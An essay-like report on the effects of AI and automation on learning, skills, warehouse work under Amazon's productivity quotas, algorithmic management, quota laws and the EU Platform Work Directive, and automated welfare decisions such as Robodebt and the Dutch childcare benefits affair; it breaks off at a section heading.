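| Average score | No AI | Plain chatbot | Tutoring chatbot |
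|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam without help | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. A school that looked only at practice scores would have called it a success. The students would not have corrected the mistake, because those who used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less. Students who used the tutoring chatbot thought it had improved their exam scores, but it had not.

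The plain chatbot gave the right answer only 51% of the time, but its mistakes do not seem to have misled students on the exam. Bastani and colleagues matched each exam problem to its practice problem and found that where the chatbot tended to reason wrongly about the practice problem, its users did no worse than usual on the exam version. Students seem to have copied its answers without reading them closely. Their most common message to it was "What is the answer?", and its arithmetic errors lowered their practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although students of that age should find arithmetic easier to check. That looks like automation bias, or like students who did not care enough to check.

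The comparison shows that the harm depends on what the designers built the tool to do. A chatbot built to finish the problem let students skip the effort they would have learned from, while one built for learning made them do some of the work. High practice scores need not mean less learning, because the tutoring version produced the highest practice scores without reducing exam results.

However, the tutoring version both withheld solutions and had the right answers, and the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of these two differences. Despite the teachers' preparation, students who used it scored about the same on the exams as students who used a textbook, with a plausible range from about 9% worse to 7% better. The exams also took place immediately after practice, in a single school, so they can't show how the chatbots affect learning over a whole year.

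### Results from other trials

Most later trials found that the tool's design matters. *AI Cosmos* (2026) randomly assigned 54 people learning to program to a plain chatbot or to one of two tools that did not give complete solutions. One of these two, also called AI Cosmos, added a workbench for running and debugging code, and its users improved most. The evidence is weak because the developers tested their own system and no group had more than 19 people.

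*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that students learned more with AI tools that teachers built for their own courses. Many tools coached students through a problem without revealing the answer. One explained errors in Python exercises but would not write code that counted towards a grade. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes a mentoring programme in which an AI that could not supply answers helped disadvantaged students to manage their own learning.

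Seeing a full solution doesn't always prevent learning, though. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* tested ChatGPT's worked solutions to mathematics problems. Among 274 participants, those who received this help improved by 17%, compared with a statistically insignificant 1.85% for those who received none. The Turkish students without AI had their notes and textbooks, which makes them a harder group to outperform. Students who read the worked examples in textbooks learn from them too.

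*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) accepts that AI assistance can raise immediate performance while leaving unaided ability unchanged or lower, but says current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. Experiments can measure what people learn, but only in small groups. Companies' records of AI use cover millions of people but contain only what those people produced with the tool. A firm's output could therefore rise for years without the firm knowing whether its junior staff were becoming competent.

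### Engagement and control in education

Educational software makers have the same difficulty as the makers of feeds, because clicks, time on task and completed lessons are easy to count. Activity often predicts short-term learning, since students who solve problems generally learn more than students who only watch videos. But it doesn't necessarily show that a student is directing her own education.

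In *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?*, Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec (2026) propose asking who has the authority to make each decision about a student's learning, and who can refuse or reverse it. Suppose two students each finish forty lessons. One compared several topics, chose statistics because she wants to work in public health, and skipped a unit she already knew. The other pressed "next" forty times. Their completion rates are identical, but the software made nearly all of the second student's decisions. A third student who stopped after ten lessons because they no longer served her purpose would count as a failure by that measure, even though she exercised the most control.

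Giving learners more control over their path also does not always improve learning. Borchers and colleagues describe an experiment with a Python course in which giving learners more choice and information increased their engagement and motivation but did not improve their results. The experimenters blamed the burden of making so many decisions. Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung, who studies AI tutors, says in the Mack Institute's *Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung On More Effective Classroom AI* that students often don't know their own level or what to ask, so a tutor that waits for questions may be of little use to them.

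A beginner may therefore be right to let the software plan her course, but she would lose agency if she never learned to plan for herself. Borchers and colleagues recommend giving learners a limited number of decisions that they can understand and reverse, and helping them make such choices over time. A school could check whether this works by withdrawing the recommendations for a fortnight and asking students to plan their own study, since completion rates collected while the recommendations are on don't show whether students can plan without them.

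AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier* cites a trial in which personalisation raised engagement in one section of an app by 60%. The 7,750 users also spent more time reading and completed more difficult stories. These results are a better sign than clicks alone, but they do not show whether a child can now choose a book for herself.

Borchers and colleagues offer a framework, not evidence that software is reducing students' control, and they call the extent of any such loss an open empirical question. They reviewed papers from one conference on large-scale learning and found ten relevant studies, none of which measured agency as something distinct. Authority to decide is also only part of agency, because a student may have every option open to her and still lack the knowledge to choose well.

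### When losing a skill is harmless

People have long given up skills that tools made unnecessary. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a sailor who has GPS and can no longer steer by the stars. She seems to have lost little, since her aim is to know where she is and GPS is more accurate than a sextant. She can use the hours she saves on practice to read the weather or teach her children to sail.

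A simple calculation shows how far reliability supports this argument. Suppose a tool is available in a share $a$ of cases and wrong in a share $e$ of those. Its user catches a share $c$ of its errors, and fails in a share $u$ of the cases she has to handle alone. Her overall rate of failure is

$$F = a\,e\,(1-c) + (1-a)\,u.$$

Suppose a tool is available 99% of the time and wrong 1% of the time. A practised user catches 80% of the tool's errors and fails in 5% of cases when working without it. A user who has lost the skill catches only 10% of the errors and fails in half of cases without the tool.

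| | Failures per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Practised person without the tool | 50 |
| Person who has lost the skill, with the tool | 14 |
| Practised person with the tool | 2.5 |

An unskilled user with the tool does much better than a skilled person without it, so adopting the tool was right. But she fails more than five times as often as she would if she had kept up the skill. If the tool became ten times as reliable on both counts, the skill would prevent only about one failure per 1,000 cases, down from eleven. That may not be worth months of sextant practice to a weekend sailor, but for an airline pilot one crash in a thousand flights would be a catastrophe.

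The second term of the formula covers cases where the tool is unavailable. A sailor whose GPS signal is jammed has to navigate with whatever skill she still has, and the Polish doctors had to rely on their own skill when the software was off. A hospital can reduce the risk by keeping a spare machine, but a spare GPS receiver is useless if the signal is jammed. When the same failure affects everybody at once, the loss of people who can do the task without the tool becomes a problem for the whole society.

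A tool that is always available can still make errors, and catching them may require a narrower set of skills than doing the job. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing out of their quiz partly because they expect people to need it less. They tested debugging, code reading and concepts because people need those skills to supervise AI. A programmer who forgets how to spell a command has lost little, since the computer will reject a misspelling. She is much less useful as a safeguard if she can't tell that a program returns the wrong patient's records.

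A second AI system could do the checking instead, but that works only if the two systems make different mistakes, and somebody still has to decide when they disagree. Greater reliability can also make people worse at checking. In the formula, $c$ is fixed, but people who have seen a machine get 999 answers right have little reason to examine the thousandth, and Bainbridge's point about attention suggests that they could not keep checking carefully for long even if they tried.

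A reliable tool does not make up for the loss of a skill that people use to work out what they value. Sharma and colleagues say that losing a skill disempowers someone if she needs it to see the world accurately, to judge by her own values or to act on them. For example, a woman writing a eulogy for her father might discover, as she tries out sentences and rejects them, that she admired his patience more than his success. A chatbot could produce a better speech in ten seconds, but it can't reliably report what she values most about him if she has not yet made up her mind. GPS, by contrast, can reliably tell a sailor her position because that position doesn't depend on whether she can find it herself.

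None of the three main studies tested this kind of skill, so the argument rests on examples, and it doesn't mean that such tools always do damage. The woman might read the chatbot's draft, feel annoyed that it dwells on her father's career, and so realise what she wants to say. She would then be using the tool much like the programmers who asked questions about the code it had written for them. If she read the draft aloud unchanged because the funeral was in an hour, she would save time but miss the chance to work out what she wanted to say.

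## Work paced by productivity targets

Software sets a warehouse worker's next task and her pace, so she has far less choice about how she uses it than a programmer, who can write some of her own code if she worries about losing her skills. Amazon's warehouses are the best-documented case. *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (Senate HELP Committee, 2024) describes them, drawing on 135 interviews with workers and 285 documents from the company. The majority staff of the US Senate's Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) wrote the report under Senator Bernie Sanders, a long-standing critic of Amazon.

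### How software sets the pace

In a robotic warehouse, a machine brings a tall container of goods to a picker. A screen shows her which item to take, she scans it and puts it in a bin, and the next container arrives. The software uses the scans to calculate her rate, the number of items she handles per hour, and her takt time, the average number of seconds between scans. It also adds up the time she is inactive or logged off without a valid reason.

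Workers told the Committee that Amazon expected them to pick as many as 450 items an hour, or to fill and seal as many as 600 small packages. At 600 an hour, a packer repeats the same movements every six seconds, or 5,400 times in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks. One man had to average no more than 13 seconds between scans, and toilet trips and machine faults counted against his average.

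Some managers post rankings in common areas or message workers their rank, such as eighth out of 63. At several sites, junior managers must find the slowest workers and coach them every day. Amazon may discipline the slowest 5% of people doing the same job at the same site. Repeated warnings can lead to dismissal, though the company says this is rare.

Idle time can also lead to a warning. In December 2023, the software recorded 48 idle minutes for a worker who said he had needed the toilet several times. After hearing his explanation, his manager excused 14 minutes for the trips and gave him a written warning for the other 34.

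Amazon denies that it has fixed quotas. In its rebuttal to the Committee, it says it bases its expectations on what the team at each site achieves in a given week, so most people can meet them. This protects workers from a target that nobody can reach, but it also means the target can rise when they speed up. In 2020, a worker in the slowest 5% was eligible for discipline only if her rate was at most half of the expected one. Suppose such a worker picks 160 items an hour when the expected rate is 300. She is above the threshold of 150, but if her colleagues speed up and the expected rate rises to 340, the threshold becomes 170 and she is eligible for a warning without having slowed down.

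### From Taylor's stopwatch to the scanner

Managers timed manual work long before they had scanners. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor argued that managers should study each task with a stopwatch, find the best way to do it and train workers to follow that method exactly. His most famous example was a labourer he called Schmidt, who loaded pig iron at Bethlehem Steel. Schmidt lifted and rested when a supervisor told him to. According to Taylor, Schmidt's daily load rose from 12.5 tons to 47.5, and his daily pay from $1.15 to $1.85. Historians have since shown that Taylor embellished the story.

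In Amazon's system, as in Taylor's, managers and engineers plan the work and someone else carries it out. Taylor timed a few workers to set a standard, but Amazon's scanners time every worker on every item. A slow hour that a foreman would have missed or forgiven stays on record, and software can compare it with everyone else's and flag it automatically.

The two systems also differ on rest and pay. Taylor calculated that a man carrying 92-pound pieces of iron should be under load for only 43% of the day, so he treated rest as part of the method. Amazon can warn workers for unexplained rest. Taylor thought workers who hit a demanding target should earn much more, but Amazon workers told the Committee that beating their rate brought no bonus or promotion. Some Amazon sites held contests for snacks or vouchers, against company policy.

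Continuous measurement can also protect workers. A record of each person's work makes it harder for a supervisor to reward friends. Software that counts movements could be used to alert a picker to stop before she hurts her back, but Amazon considered that use and decided against it.

### When a quota offends against dignity

According to Immanuel Kant, we must never treat a person merely as a means. The word "merely" matters because every employer uses workers as a means to some end. A company treats a picker merely as a means if it knows its pace will injure her but keeps it up because she is cheap to replace. The University of Twente's *What algorithms cannot manage* describes a related worry that employers who manage by algorithm treat workers as data points and not as people.

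A second account of dignity emphasises discretion and voice. A worker may want to decide the order of her tasks, or to explain why an hour went badly to someone who can act on what she says. A quota can prevent her from doing either, even if it never hurts her and her employer wishes her well.

Lamers and colleagues (2022), in *A Capability Approach to worker dignity under Algorithmic Management*, offer a third account of dignity, based on capabilities. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something that a person has reason to value, such as staying healthy or having the energy to play with her children after work. On this account, a quota damages dignity if it takes such opportunities away, while software that adds to them can promote dignity. Meijerink (2021), in *The duality of algorithmic management*, likewise argues that the same algorithms can both restrict and foster workers'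 autonomy. For example, an app might dictate a courier's route but let him choose his hours.

The three accounts lead to different conclusions about a well-paid worker who accepts a fast pace. Suppose a picker earns twice the local wage, knew the rate when she applied and could easily get a slower job. It is hard to say that her employer treats her merely as a means, because she agreed to the arrangement and it serves her own plans. But if the company hides evidence that the pace causes back injuries, she has not really agreed to that risk.

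A picker's lack of discretion over her pace need not degrade her. Violinists in an orchestra also play at a pace someone else sets, and few people would call that degrading. She has more reason to complain if she can't challenge a mistaken software warning. Whether she loses capabilities depends on her body and the shift. High pay might let her retire at fifty, but it wouldn't make up for everything she had lost if her shoulder no longer worked by then.

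A fast pace is therefore not an indignity in itself, but it becomes one if the employer hides the risk, if workers can't contest the employer's judgements, or if the work leaves them injured or too exhausted for life outside it. This last harm is the easiest to measure, and Amazon's own staff tried to measure it.

### Amazon's studies of speed and injury

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, injuries at Amazon's warehouses fell to 40% below their 2019 level. The company had paused discipline for slowness and offered unlimited unpaid time off. A team called Project Soteria then analysed 28 weeks of data on about 423,000 employees to find the cause of the drop. According to the documents the Committee obtained, the team found that both policies had helped. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after her first warning for slowness. Workers were also 15% less likely to report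 an injury for every 15 extra hours of flexible time off.

Soteria's evidence is weaker than it appears from these figures. The pandemic changed many things at once, so it is hard to isolate the effects of two policies. Someone whose back already hurts may slow down, receive a warning and report the injury later, so the warning may not have caused it. Workers with time off available may also stay home when sore instead of reporting an injury.

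The team asked to keep both policies, and Amazon's leaders refused. They wanted recommendations that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity" or on-time delivery. Soteria began looking for the highest rate that would not increase injuries. It calculated that pickers could go from 282 items an hour to 341, but only if Amazon also made several other changes, including full staffing and over 600% more unpaid time off.

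In 2022 Soteria proposed a pause of 10 to 15 seconds before each new container arrived. Amazon asked a second team, Core AI, to check the analysis. Core AI found no statistically significant causal link between speed and injury. In its data, people who averaged 250 items an hour had just over half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that slower workers might simply be more prone to injury.

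The targets could still be causing injuries despite that result. For example, strong workers might pick 300 items an hour, with 2% injured each year, while weaker workers pick 200, with 5% injured. If a higher target pushed them to 330 and 220 items, their injury rates might rise to 3% and 7%. The faster group would still have the lower injury rate, even though the higher target had led to more injuries in both groups. Core AI acknowledged that it had no data on the rates Amazon expected of workers, and that it could not follow individuals over time to see who had slowed down because they were already hurt.

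In about 2021, Project Elderwand studied the effect of picking on workers' backs. It recommended a limit of 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, compared with an average of 2,398, and estimated that this would cut the risk of muscle and joint injuries by 19.1%. The limit would also cut picks by 19.1%, so the team seems to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to picks. But Elderwand also found that each extra 100 picks raised the risk by 0.7% to 0.9%, and at that rate the limit would reduce injuries by only about 4%. There is still a case for some limit, but its benefit is much less certain than the 19.1% estimate suggests.

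Elderwand proposed enforcing the limit with software that would stop assigning tasks to anyone working too fast. Amazon says a pilot showed that this was ineffective. The Committee quotes an Amazon witness who explained that the software could not enforce the limit. The team had warned before the pilot that it would be too small to measure any effect on injuries. The pilot therefore seems to show only that the software failed to slow people down, which leaves open whether a slower pace would protect them.

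A third trial suggests that warehouse work can be made safer without slowing it much. In 2021, pickers at a warehouse in Washington State spent at least a quarter of each shift on a different job, and their muscle and joint injuries halved. Their picking rate fell from 300 items an hour to 260 at first, but by the end it was higher than before the trial. The evidence is limited because the trial covered one site for three months, and the Committee found no sign that Amazon made the programme permanent.

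Amazon calls Soteria unsound and says it never used the analysis. It also reports that a judge in Washington State heard six weeks of testimony, ruled that regulators had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous, and cancelled the citations against the company. Amazon says the decision stood after an appeal. The ruling is a serious setback for the critics, but it does not establish that the pace was safe.

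The documents are better evidence of the company's priorities than of the size of the danger. Amazon rejected Soteria's first proposals because they might slow the work, two years before anyone at the company is known to have criticised Soteria's methods. Amazon required safety measures to preserve productivity, much as Facebook required its attempts to reduce false content to preserve engagement.

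### Why injury rates are hard to compare

American employers must record work injuries that need more than first aid. The standard rate is

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{recorded injuries} \times 200{,}000}{\text{hours worked}},$$

where 200,000 is the number of hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year. Amazon looks dangerous or fairly safe depending on the comparison:

| Comparison for 2023 | Amazon | Industry average |
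|---|---|---|
| All warehouses | 6.54 | 4.8 |
| Warehouses with at least 1,000 employees | 6.54 | 5.4 |
| Courier and express delivery | 6.3 | 9.7 |

Amazon prefers the second comparison because the buildings it includes have 1,400 employees on average. The Committee objects that only 168 of Amazon's 419 warehouses have more than 1,000 employees. Both figures can be right, since a few very large buildings raise the average.

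A bigger problem is that Amazon employs nearly 80% of the people who work in American warehouses of that size, so the industry average it compares itself with largely reflects its own injury rate. If a firm with 80% of an industry's workers has 6 injuries per 100 workers and everyone else has 3, the industry average is 5.4. The firm's rate then looks only 11% worse than average, even though it is twice everyone else's. When the Committee removed Amazon from the warehouse figures, Amazon's rate was nearly double that of the rest in each year from 2017 to 2023.

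Even that comparison does not isolate the effect of pace. Picking small items by hand strains the body differently from moving pallets with a forklift, and the official category includes warehouses that do either kind of work. Amazon also objects that its competitors file their injuries under different industry codes (The Nation, 2024). Employers may also differ in how honestly they record injuries. The Committee suspects that Amazon's first-aid centres keep some injuries out of its records, while the company says that federal investigators found only small clerical errors.

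Amazon emphasises injuries that keep people off work for at least a day, which have fallen much faster than recorded injuries overall. But a company can lower that number by giving injured people lighter duties instead of sending them home. The Nation cites an analysis by the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, which found 5.1 such "light duty" cases per 100 Amazon workers, compared with 1.6 at other warehouses. Light duty may help people recover, but Amazon's greater use of it makes the fall in lost-time injuries weaker evidence that the work has become safer.

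Amazon reports that recorded injuries at its American warehouses fell by 16% in 2025 and by 39% since 2019, though the lost-time rate did not change in 2025. The Committee objects that 2019 was an unusually bad year to use as a baseline. But applying Amazon's 39% reduction to the Committee's 2019 figure of 9.01 gives about 5.5 for 2025, still roughly a quarter below the 2017 level.

The improvement has not satisfied Amazon's critics. In *Failure to Deliver* (2025), the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, calculates that serious injuries in 2024 were still nearly twice as common at Amazon's warehouses as at others. It also reports that 38% of the company's American warehouse staff worked at sites where the injury rate had risen that year.

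Amazon argues that the Committee's theory must be wrong because deliveries got faster while injuries fell. However, the company also says faster delivery comes from keeping goods closer to customers, not from pushing workers harder. If so, delivery times are weak evidence of how fast workers were picking, and the trend cannot show whether a higher picking rate causes injuries.

Comparing sites within one company avoids some of these problems. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared Amazon's robotic and conventional warehouses, using records from more than 150 sites between 2016 and 2019. The robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more injuries that were less severe, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026). The researchers found evidence that faster work contributed to the increase. Robots apparently took over some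 dangerous lifting and walking, but workers then repeated the same movements more often. Amazon did not assign robots to sites at random, though, and its warehouses have changed since 2019.

### Monitoring and autonomy in other workplaces

Algorithmic management is common well beyond warehouses. For *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (2025), the OECD surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms in six of its mostly rich member countries. Among American firms, 90% used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. Managers often said the tools improved their decisions, but nearly two-thirds of those who used them had some concern, such as unclear accountability, reasoning they could not follow, or too little protection for workers' health. Because the survey did not ask workers, it is better evidence of how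 widespread the tools are than of how they affect workers.

Some workers prefer a machine's instructions. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bing Bai, Hengchen Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers randomly assigned pickers to receive their lists of items from a machine or from a person, and used the same rule to allocate the lists in both groups. Pickers who got their lists from the machine thought the process considerably fairer, by about one standard deviation, and worked 16% to 18% faster. Those who got them from a person may have suspected favouritism. The experiment varied only who seemed to hand out the work, so it can't show how workers feel about rankings or automatic warnings.

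Measurement can also raise pay. Edward Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000) reports that output per worker rose by 44% when Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, began tracking each fitter's output and paying by the job. About half of the gain came from the same people doing more, and their pay rose by about 10%. They kept a guaranteed hourly wage, so they still had an income in a bad week. Lazear did not measure what the faster pace did to their health.

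Monitoring may improve safety if it measures safety. Bradley Staats and colleagues studied hospital staff who wore sensors that recorded whether they cleaned their hands (*Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, 2017). Compliance rose sharply at first, but the gains faded after about two years. Where hospitals stopped monitoring, compliance fell below its original level. Staff may have come to treat handwashing as something they did for the sensor.

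Monitoring seems to achieve less on average than its sellers promise. In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 workers and found no overall link between monitoring and performance, and a weak correlation of about 0.11 with stress. Workers had better attitudes towards monitoring that was open and less invasive. The average combines very different systems, though, and results from a call centre that records one call in fifty are a poor guide to the effects of timing every scan in a warehouse.

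There is experimental evidence that control over one's work improves well-being. Phyllis Moen, Erin Kelly and colleagues randomly assigned teams in a large company's IT division to a programme that gave them more say over when and where they worked and trained their managers to be more supportive (*Does a Flexibility/Support Organizational Initiative Improve High-Tech Employees' Well-Being?*, 2016). A year later, employees in the programme were less stressed and burnt out than their colleagues. Because the programme changed both control and management, the improvement can't be attributed to control alone. Warehouse pickers also can't work from home, so the result may apply better to office staff with output targets, such as the engineers whose company told them to double their merged pull requests.

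None of these studies randomly assigned warehouse workers to higher or lower quotas and then tracked their health. Such a trial would be the most direct test of the strong claim. Amazon could run one fairly easily, since it already varies quotas by site and by week.

### Quota laws in American states

By December 2024, four American states, including California and New York, had passed laws that regulate quotas directly, according to the Committee. California's law requires large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of each quota and the penalty for missing it. It also forbids quotas that stop people from taking their breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. A federal bill described by Senator Markey's office (2024) would prohibit dangerous speed quotas and require employers to disclose their quotas.

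These laws leave employers free to set a demanding pace. They mainly give workers information, which matters most to someone like the well-paid picker, who can only accept a risk if she knows about it. A written quota also gives workers something to challenge, since they would find it much harder to argue that a target leaves no time for the toilet if they didn't know what the target was.

Enforcement depends on what counts as a quota. In June 2024 California fined Amazon $5.9 million for allegedly breaking the law at two warehouses, according to Associated Press' *Amazon Prime Day is a major cause of injuries for warehouse workers* (2024). Amazon replied that it compares workers with their peers and has no fixed quotas to disclose. If that defence succeeded, a company could avoid the law by ranking workers instead of giving them a number, even though a worker who must stay out of the bottom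 5% knows even less about how fast they need to work.

*State Probes Alleged Amazon Safety Violations at Staten Island Warehouse* (Irizarry Aponte) reports a similar dispute in New York, where the state's labour department opened an investigation in November 2026 of an Amazon warehouse with about 6,000 employees. Workers complain that the company does not give them their quotas in writing. One said that supervisors had told him to handle 150 units an hour while managers called 250 the "new normal" among themselves. Amazon says it complies with the law and repeats that it has no fixed quotas. A newer New York law also addresses physical harm by requiring warehouses to find and reduce the risk of strain injuries.

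### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 creates a presumption that people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, are employees if the platform controls how they work, unless the platform proves otherwise. According to Internet Policy Review's *A window of opportunity at risk*, earlier drafts listed specific signs of control, but the final text leaves member states to define much of what counts as control.

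Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and what factors those systems use. They may not process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or collect data while she is not working. Only a human may decide to suspend or close her account. She can demand written reasons and ask for a review, and the platform must correct a decision that infringed her rights. Platforms also may not use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on employed workers or endanger their health.

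These duties match the accounts of dignity quite closely. The duties to explain and review decisions give people a voice, and the ban on undue pressure protects their capabilities. The ban may be the strongest of these rules because it applies to the pace of work itself, but courts will have to decide how much pressure is undue.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law, and many started late. DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026) reports that Germany was still drafting its law in May. *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026) describes progress across the EU as slow in August. The Czech government had published a draft by then, but expected its main provisions to apply only from 1 January 2027, a month after the deadline. Hungary had taken no steps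 when the law firm CMS published *From gig to guarantee*. These accounts all predate the deadline, so they do not show which countries met it.

The directive does not cover ordinary warehouse employees, and Germany had no plans to extend its law beyond platform work. Amazon's pickers in Europe therefore still depend mainly on general employment and data protection law, which the French regulator used against the company's idle-time indicators.

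A requirement that a human decide dismissals would be useful to warehouse workers. In the United States, Las Vegas warehouse worker Lashone Brown alleges in a lawsuit that Amazon's attendance system recorded his approved medical leave as unexcused absence and automatically dismissed him while he was recovering from surgery, according to Black Enterprise's *Amazon Warehouse Worker Fired While Recovering From On-The-Job Injuries, Lawsuit Says*. Amazon said it had not yet received the lawsuit and could not comment. A manager who had to read his file before dismissing him might have noticed the leave, if she had time to read it and the authority to overrule the software.

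## Decisions about people made for speed and accuracy

A manager who reads the file before every dismissal spends time that an automated system would save. Welfare offices, courts and lenders also choose between reviewing each case and automating the decision, but they have far more cases, and most of their automated decisions may well be right. A person can still make three separate claims on the institution that decides about her: a correct result, reasons that address her own case, and access to someone who can change the decision.

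Suppose a council's software stops a woman's housing benefit because its records show a partner living with her. The decision is wrong if he moved out last year. Even if he still lives there and the decision is correct, she needs to know the reason for it. If her letter reads only "your entitlement has changed", she can't tell which fact mattered or what she could do about it. When the record is wrong, a clerk might explain the mistake but be unable to correct it, and she still couldn't pay her rent.

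Systems that make decisions about people are usually designed for accuracy, which measures only whether their results are correct. That may be enough when little is at stake, as with a library fine, because few people want a hearing about one.

### What 95% accuracy leaves behind

A system that decides 100,000 cases with 95% accuracy gets 5,000 of them wrong. Suppose the cases are benefit claims, 2,000 of the claimants have cheated, and the system classifies 95% of cheats and 95% of honest people correctly. It catches 1,900 cheats, misses 100 and flags 4,900 honest people, so 72% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. (A system that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate.)

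The outcome for those 4,900 people depends on whether the claimant or the office has to prove its case. One office might stop payments at once and leave claimants to appeal. If a fifth of the honest people appeal and 90% of those appeals succeed, 882 people get their money back. Another office might have to confirm each flag with evidence before it stops a payment. If its staff catch 90% of the false flags, 4,410 honest people never lose a payment.

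| | Claimant must appeal | Office must confirm first |
|---|---|---|
| Honest people flagged | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Mistakes corrected | 882 | 4,410 |
| Honest people who lose their benefit | 4,018 | 490 |

To do as well without changing its procedure, the office that relies on appeals would need software that judged 99.4% of honest claimants correctly. Checking is also practical in this example, because staff examine 6,800 files instead of 100,000. The 90% figure is too high if reviewers tend to approve whatever the software suggests, a tendency known as automation bias.

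### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's government ran a debt recovery scheme, known as Robodebt, that put the burden of proof on claimants. Its aim was to save money. Catherine Holmes, who led the official inquiry, wrote that public servants had gone to great lengths to help ministers "on a quest for savings", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

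The software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her earnings of A$26,000 average A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. If each dollar of income reduces the benefit by 50 cents, the software calculates that the government overpaid her by A$500 in each of 13 fortnights, giving her a debt of A$6,500 when she owes nothing.

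She then had to explain the discrepancy or accept the debt. Explaining it often meant finding years-old payslips and bank statements, although the department had the power to demand those documents itself, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The letters did not explain the basis of the debt, as UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* notes, so people could hardly tell what they had to disprove.

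The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) reports that the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each, and recovered A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The judgment adds that the government kept using income averaging as proof of a debt even though a tribunal had repeatedly rejected it. People who appealed could therefore win their own cases without changing the method officials used against everyone else. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that agencies identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues and bring them to senior officials' attention.

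Redress took years. In 2020 the government decided to cancel all debts based on averaging, and in 2021 a court approved a settlement of A$112 million. Almost a third of the class action's 648,000 members received no payment from it, according to *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient* (Williams, McEwan and Carter, 2021). The judge, Bernard Murphy, called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known it was unlawful (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Federal Court of Australia, 2021). Holmes's inquiry then uncovered what she described as dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. In June 2026 another judge set aside the old settlement and approved a new one that included A$475 million in compensation. The New Daily (2026) puts the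 government's total bill at more than A$2.4 billion.

Automation explains the scale of Robodebt better than it explains the error. The policy treated an average as proof, and clerks applying the same rule with calculators would have produced the same false debts, though not as fast. At the peak in 2017 the department was sending 20,000 notices a week, according to *Robodebt*, an account by the Australian Greens, a political party. A clerk who telephoned the woman in the example would also have quickly learned that she had worked for only half the year.

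The Royal Commission recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear path to review, that agencies explain the process in plain language, and that independent experts be able to inspect the rules. It also wanted debt recovery to generally stop while someone disputes the debt. The legal scholar Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better than before but do little about the structural causes.

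### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019. It stopped their childcare benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes over tiny mistakes, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Under such a rule, a mother who could not account for €200 of the €10,000 she had received might owe all of it.

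The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and justice", 2024), blames all three branches of government for what happened. Parliament passed laws that made claimants responsible for the accuracy of complicated information and removed the distinction between fraud and error. Administrative courts knew how devastating the results were but failed to protect people. Budget cuts led agencies to count on recovered benefits as income, which gave them a reason to look for fraud even where there was none.

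Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that helped decide whom to investigate by giving each application a risk score. The highest-scoring applications went to an official, who was not told why the model had selected them. Dual nationality counted as a risk factor. The inquiry found that this kind of risk-based supervision had violated rights to privacy and equal treatment.

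But officials made the final decisions. "They were not automated decisions," a witness told the inquiry, according to NL Times. "Someone purposefully made that decision." The risk scores influenced which families came under suspicion, and the law determined how much they lost. Choosing families by lottery would have spread the harm more evenly across nationalities, but the repayment rule would still have ruined people over small mistakes. It would also have done so if the model had been perfectly accurate.

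The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the government offered recognised victims at least €30,000 each. Courts had removed 3,104 children from affected families, though it is unclear how many would have stayed at home without the debts. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reports that, of 722 families who asked for help, 30 had obtained more visiting rights and 23 had their children back by early 2024. The inquiry recommended a right to personal contact with the government, which would at least let people dispute decisions with a person.

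### The case against predictive optimisation

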